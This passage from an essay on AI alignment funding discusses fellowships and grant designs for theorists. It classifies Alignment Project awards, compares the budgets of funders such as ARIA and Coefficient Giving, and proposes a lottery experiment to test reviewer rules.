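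The unknown theorist also depends more on the grant. Tsimerman had a professorship and a place at OpenAI before Coefficient Giving offered him $10 million, so he could probably have worked on AI safety without it, though he might not have brought 30 colleagues. Without a grant, the philosopher may take a job in another field. A funder should compare what each would do with and without the money, which can favour the weaker candidate.

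A funder would have to support about 42 unknown theorists at these odds to expect one success, and its staff may not have time to find them. Regrantors already know some of these theorists, so a large funder could give regrantors the job of finding them.

Track records in theoretical work also build up slowly, as citations to highly novel papers do, so a funder who relies on track records will favour people who spent their early careers on safer problems. Karikó would have been a poor choice by this standard for much of her career.

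### How an unknown theorist could become known

Some fellowships choose people before they have much of a record. The Future of Life Institute offers fellowships, funded by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, that can pay for the five years of a doctorate. That gives a student time to abandon a bad definition and start again, although the student must also satisfy a supervisor and write a thesis. Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, offers fellowships of about three months, in which a physicist or philosopher can find out whether her ideas apply to AI. AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme, supports both early-career and senior academics, but on many problems besides alignment.

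All three also accept experimenters, so choosing people doesn't guarantee that any of them will be theorists. Selectors who find experiments easier to understand than theory will probably also find it easier to spot promising experimenters. A fellowship could correct for this by reserving places for theorists, just as a grant call can reserve money for theory.

Fellows also face a funding gap when the fellowship ends. A doctoral student who has spent five years on agent foundations may have two good papers and a few admirers, and that record does not usually win a large grant in 12 days. Resolution might hire her if she no longer needs much mentoring, and a regrantor might fund her for another year. She could continue much more easily if a funder offered five more years on a modest salary to the few fellows whose work had most impressed people who had read it.

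Those readers would have more evidence than a proposal or a prize provides. They could ask whether she noticed the flaws in her own definitions, whether she dropped an approach when it failed, and whether other researchers used her questions even when they rejected her answers. A funder could pay two or three people from different schools of thought to read everything she had written and report separately. The readers might cost $10,000 in total, which would add 2 per cent to the cost of a five-year grant of $100,000 a year.

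## Did theory's share of alignment funding rise?

Alignment theory and experimental alignment work both received much more money in 2026 than in 2023, so theory's share of the total may have risen or fallen. The funders behind the growth in theory funding combined the five designs in different ways.

| Programme | Who decides | Payment in stages | Length | Person or project | Conceptual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
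| Alignment Project | Expert reviewers, a moderation board and the funders | Monthly, against milestones | Mostly 6 to 24 months | Project | Eligible, but fits the criteria badly |
| ARIA's theory projects | A programme director, with outside advice | Two phases | About a year at first | Project, with freedom to switch problems | Only if it can become mathematics |
| Coefficient Giving | A grantmaker and one colleague | Part of Resolution's grant | Two or three years for some recent large grants | Mostly teams | Eligible in its 2025 call, with a high bar |
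| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders, an algorithm and Jaan Tallinn | Some pledges depend on matching funds | One-off awards | People and organisations | Eligible |
| Manifund | One regrantor | Small separate grants | Often weeks or months | Either | Eligible |
| Lightcone Commons | Individual donors and evaluators | Not yet known | Not yet known | Either | Eligible |

Alignment funders have most completely adopted the design that relies on independent small grantmakers, since three of these programmes let one enthusiastic grantmaker fund a theorist whom others would reject. ARIA adopted the programme director model in full, while Coefficient Giving took from it only the idea that fewer people should have to agree on a grant.

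Funders only partly adopted theory calls. The Alignment Project wrote questions for theoretical disciplines but had theory proposals compete with experimental ones for the same money. ARIA set money aside for theory, but a director led the selection. No programme in the table combined reserved money with a panel of theorists, and none gave its reviewers golden tickets.

Funders often pay in stages, mostly to check that work is happening. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that paid for four of the Alignment Project's awards, went further by initially committing to only one year of funding. Each team gets $165,000 (presumably Canadian) for that year and may get a second year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

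Long grants to people exist only in partial forms. Coefficient Giving backs teams it believes in, but for two or three years at a time, and five years of support goes mainly to doctoral students. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, goes further towards choosing the person by offering a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. An economist who wants to start an institute for alignment theory could apply, but a philosopher who wants five years to define agency would have to present herself as a founder.

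### Counting the Alignment Project's awards

Measuring theory's share requires a definition of theory. One workable rule is to classify each project by the main thing it promises to produce. A project is theory if that is a theorem, a definition, a mathematical model or an argument, and an experiment if it is a measurement, a data set or a working system. A project that promises both, with neither clearly the main product, is mixed. A theory project is formal if specialists in an established discipline can check it, and otherwise conceptual.

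Ten awards show how the rule works. UK AISI described three when it announced the 60 winners, and Brooks describes CIFAR's four. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, and ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes one.

| Project | Leaders | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Economics of rules and information for AI | Bergemann and Morris | Formal theory |
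| Game-theoretic safety guarantees | Jin | Formal theory |
| A mathematical model of misalignment | Van Roy | Formal theory |
| Data needed to learn honest preferences | Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | Formal theory |
| More predictable training | Silverstein and Ganguli | Mixed |
| Statistics of corrective training | Kong | Mixed |
| Probability of rare failures | Jiang | Mixed |
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Experiment |
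| Simulated physics data for testing models | Kahn | Experiment |
| Models' awareness of being tested | Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Experiment |

That makes four formal theory projects, three mixed ones, three experiments and no conceptual work. Three of these classifications are debatable. Duchi's team will study what data an AI agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences, which a statistician could answer with a theorem, an experiment or both. Kong wants to know whether corrective training after a system's release can be trusted as a safety mechanism. Jiang will apply standard statistical tools to failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. Formal theory could account for as few as three of the ten projects if Duchi's were classed as mixed, or as many as six if Kong's and Jiang's were counted as theory.

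Van Roy's project comes closest to conceptual work. He plans a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. Choosing what goes into such a model partly means deciding what the problem is, so other researchers could check every derivation and still doubt that the model describes misalignment.

Kahn's project shows why the rule is based on outputs rather than academic fields. The project uses high-energy physics and addresses theoretical questions about how models learn, but its main output is simulated data with known true parameters, so that researchers can test whether a model has found them.

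These ten awards aren't a representative sample of all 60, so any percentage for the whole round would be a guess. UK AISI chose three of them to show the range of the portfolio, and a Canadian funder and two research institutions publicised the other seven. UK AISI has published the full list of winners, so two people could classify every award separately and report how often they disagreed. They would need project summaries as well as titles, because a title like "Scientist AI" doesn't show what kind of work the project involves.

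Even a careful count would probably miss some conceptual work. Arb Research, which surveys AI safety research, tries to include early and illegible projects but admits that it mostly captures work that someone could already write a paper about. A philosopher may also describe her project as a study of regulation because she thinks the funder will understand that better. Someone who classifies grants by reading only their summaries would then put hers in the wrong category.

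The organisers' stated aims can't replace a count of what was funded. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. Two of UK AISI's advisers also endorsed the search for provable guarantees, but of the seven projects that UK AISI and CIFAR described, only Jin's project promises them.

UK AISI could also publish the number of applications and awards in each of its research areas, since every applicant had to choose one. This would separate how many theorists applied from how often they won. Suppose theory received 18 of the 60 awards, or 30 per cent. If 240 of 800 applications were for theory, theorists and experimenters had the same success rate, 7.5 per cent. If 400 of the 800 were for theory, only 4.5 per cent of theorists won, compared with 10.5 per cent of experimenters, so something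 in the selection worked against theory.

### Awards are not the same as money

Counting awards can give a very different answer from counting pounds. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which it wants to produce a single dissertation-length definition of mathematical languages. By the rule, that whole strand is formal theory. Its planned budget for two phases was about £5.4 million, while ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million. Theory therefore has 73 per cent of the projects in these two groups but only about 20 per cent of the money. Its share of the money may be higher, depending on how much of the £18 million from the cancelled competition went to theory.

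CIFAR's four awards are easier to compare because they are all the same size. One funds formal theory, two fund mixed work and one funds an experiment, so formal theory gets a quarter of both the awards and the money.

The Alignment Project's total funding is harder to calculate. The UK AI Security Institute announced that £27 million was available, and later reported on its website that the fund had awarded more than £27 million. Winners may also receive computing credits and expert help. Experimenters who train models usually need more computing than economists do, so theory's share will look smaller if the total includes these credits.

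Counting researchers would avoid some of these problems. The Tübingen grant pays for five people to work full time for two years, or ten researcher-years. A grant of the same size in pounds that paid one theorist for two years and spent the rest on computing would support only two researcher-years.

### Coefficient Giving's larger budget

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and support for people entering the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It does not divide these totals between theory and experiments.

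Theory funding can grow a lot and still fall as a share of a budget growing this fast. It would have to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026 to keep the same share. The $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute is about 1 per cent of $1 billion, the same share that $1.7 million would have been in 2024. A theory group whose grant tripled over those two years now has about half its original share.

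The answer also depends on which total is used to calculate theory's share. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million, 7 per cent of the broader total for that year. Transformer, a news publication funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, made this estimate itself and may have defined the category more narrowly than Open Philanthropy would. If theory had received $3 million that year, its share would have been 25 per cent of the narrower total but less than 2 per cent of the broader one. Using the narrower total for 2024 and the broader one for 2026 would therefore show a large fall even if theory's share of each total had stayed the same.

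One large call for proposals can also distort a single year. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records $16.6 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2022 for projects on deep learning systems, the kind of AI behind today's language models. That is more than Transformer's estimate for the whole of 2024. A comparison starting in 2022 would therefore probably show a rise in theory's share, while one starting a year earlier or later might not.

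By 2026, a few very large grants could determine whether theory's share rose. Coefficient Giving says that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from that year. The four recent AI grants it named total about $308 million.

| Recipient | Sum | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Mixed |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | Mainly experiments |
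| Epoch AI | $68 million | Data on AI progress |
| Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Mainly formal theory |

Theory has 55 per cent of this money if Resolution counts as theory, and 3 per cent if it counts as an experimental group. Resolution does both, and nobody can divide its grant properly until it has hired its research directors and given them budgets. Even with a perfect division, we still wouldn't know theory's share of the full billion, because the four grants are just examples that Coefficient Giving chose to mention.

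Grants for general running costs cause the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses. That is nearly eleven times what Manifund's regrantors gave the group in 2023, but less than half a per cent of Coefficient Giving's total for 2025. Part of it may also have paid for experiments rather than theory. To classify such a grant, a coder would have to ask the group how its staff spent their time.

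Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. Suppose a theory group and an experimental group each cost $1.5 million a year, so theory gets half the money. If the experimenters then get another $3 million for computing, theory's share falls to a quarter, even though the same people are doing the same theory. Theorists could reasonably object if the extra money would otherwise have paid for more theorists, but not if the funder had already supported every good theorist it could find.

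### Why a larger share would not prove that the designs worked

Even if a careful count showed that theory's share had risen, a larger budget could explain the rise without any change in how funders choose. The Alignment Project started with a little over £15 million, enough for about 33 projects of average size, and ended with £27 million, enough for 60. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's contribution funded more proposals that had already passed review. If theory had 8 of the top 33 places and 12 of the next 27, going further down the list would raise its share from 24 to 33 per cent. If the next 27 had instead included a higher proportion of experiments than the top 33, the same money would have reduced theory's share.

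Coefficient Giving simultaneously hired more grantmakers, required fewer approvals per grant, sought larger grants, and set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years. That team may have little interest in slow theoretical work, while a new grantmaker with a mathematical background may strongly favor it. If theorists did better afterward, a before-and-after comparison could not show that the approval rule helped them.

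AI has also become more useful for mathematics. A funder who believes Irving's argument that AI will speed up theory more than experiments has a reason to back theory under any grant design. A rise in funding for formal theory alone would not show that AI was the reason, because a call organised by academic discipline also favours formal theory and would produce the same pattern.

Applicants also adapt their proposals to the call. Open Philanthropy's 2022 list includes Surya Ganguli of Stanford among its interpretability researchers, and four years later he won an Alignment Project grant for work that mixes theory with experiments. He may have been interested in both subjects all along and proposed whichever work suited each funder. A count would then show a move towards theory even if his research had hardly changed. Coders could check by comparing each winning proposal with the applicant's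 papers from the previous three years.

Some of the new money may also have replaced other money. Jin, Kong and Jiang were established researchers who already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs when CIFAR funded their projects. The grants may have persuaded them to work on alignment, or paid for work they would have done anyway. If other funders see that the Alignment Project supports economists and complexity theorists, they may decide that those fields no longer need their money. Theory's share of one programme's funding would then rise while its share of all alignment funding stayed the same.

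UK AISI could study this by asking all 101 of its shortlisted teams, 41 of which won nothing, what they have worked on since, who paid for it and how far they changed their ideas to fit the call. If most of the unsuccessful theorists continued their work anyway, the grants made less difference than they appear to from the list of winners. The winners' proposals were presumably better on average, so the fairest comparison would be between teams that only just won and teams that only just lost.

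### Two rules for one pool of applications

A funder can also use a lottery for borderline grants to compare two grant designs, if it applies both to the same applications. Suppose it can pay for 60 projects. Under the generalist rule, reviewers from all fields score every proposal, and the 60 proposals with the highest average scores win. Under the specialist rule, experts score only proposals in their own field, and a fixed number of places goes to theory. Neither set of reviewers sees the other's scores.

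If the two rules agree on 35 projects, the funder pays for all of them. Each rule also picks 25 projects that the other rejects, most of them probably near the cut-off, and the funder draws lots among these to award its remaining 25 grants.

| Chosen by | Proposals | Funded |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 35 | 35 |
| Generalist rule only | 25 | 12 or 13, by lot |
| Specialist rule only | 25 | 12 or 13, by lot |
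| Neither | All the rest | 0 |

Years later, judges who don't know which rule chose each project assess the results. If the specialist rule's projects did better than the generalist rule's, specialists are better at choosing. The judges also assess what the lottery's losers did in the same years. The difference between winners and losers shows what the grants achieved, though it will understate their effect if many losers found money elsewhere. The funder still pays for 60 projects, so the only extra costs are the second set of reviews and the later judging.

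One round would fund too few projects to compare the two rules. Suppose 10 per cent of projects funded under the generalist rule prove useful, compared with 30 per cent under the specialist rule. With a dozen projects in each group, the funder would expect about one success under the generalist rule and four under the specialist rule, a difference that could easily be due to luck. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual standard of statistical significance, the funder would need about 60 projects in each group, or five rounds. Several funders could reach that number sooner by using the same two rules and pooling their results.

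Breakthroughs are too rare for any realistic number of rounds to show whether one group produces more of them. If the true success rates were 2 and 4 per cent, the funder would need more than 1,100 projects in each group to detect the difference. The judges would therefore have to look for more common achievements, such as a theorem that other researchers use or an objection that changes what they work on. A rule that is good at finding these may still be bad at finding the most important idea.

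Conceptual work would be hardest to judge, so the funder could give the same papers to judges from rival schools and publish each judge's verdict separately. If the judges disagreed about nearly everything, that would show that the test can't compare the rules for conceptual work, and the funder should not hide this by averaging the verdicts. The judges would recognise many of the authors, but they wouldn't need to know which rule had chosen each one.

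The test doesn't measure how a call affects who applies, which may matter more than how the funder chooses among applicants. A funder could study that separately and much faster. It could send 200 mathematics and philosophy departments a general invitation to work on AI safety, and attach ten theoretical questions to the invitations for a randomly chosen half. Within weeks, the funder would know whether the questions brought in more theorists, and reviewers who hadn't seen either invitation could judge whether the extra proposals were any good. The UK AI Security Institute could try this with its next academic grant programme.
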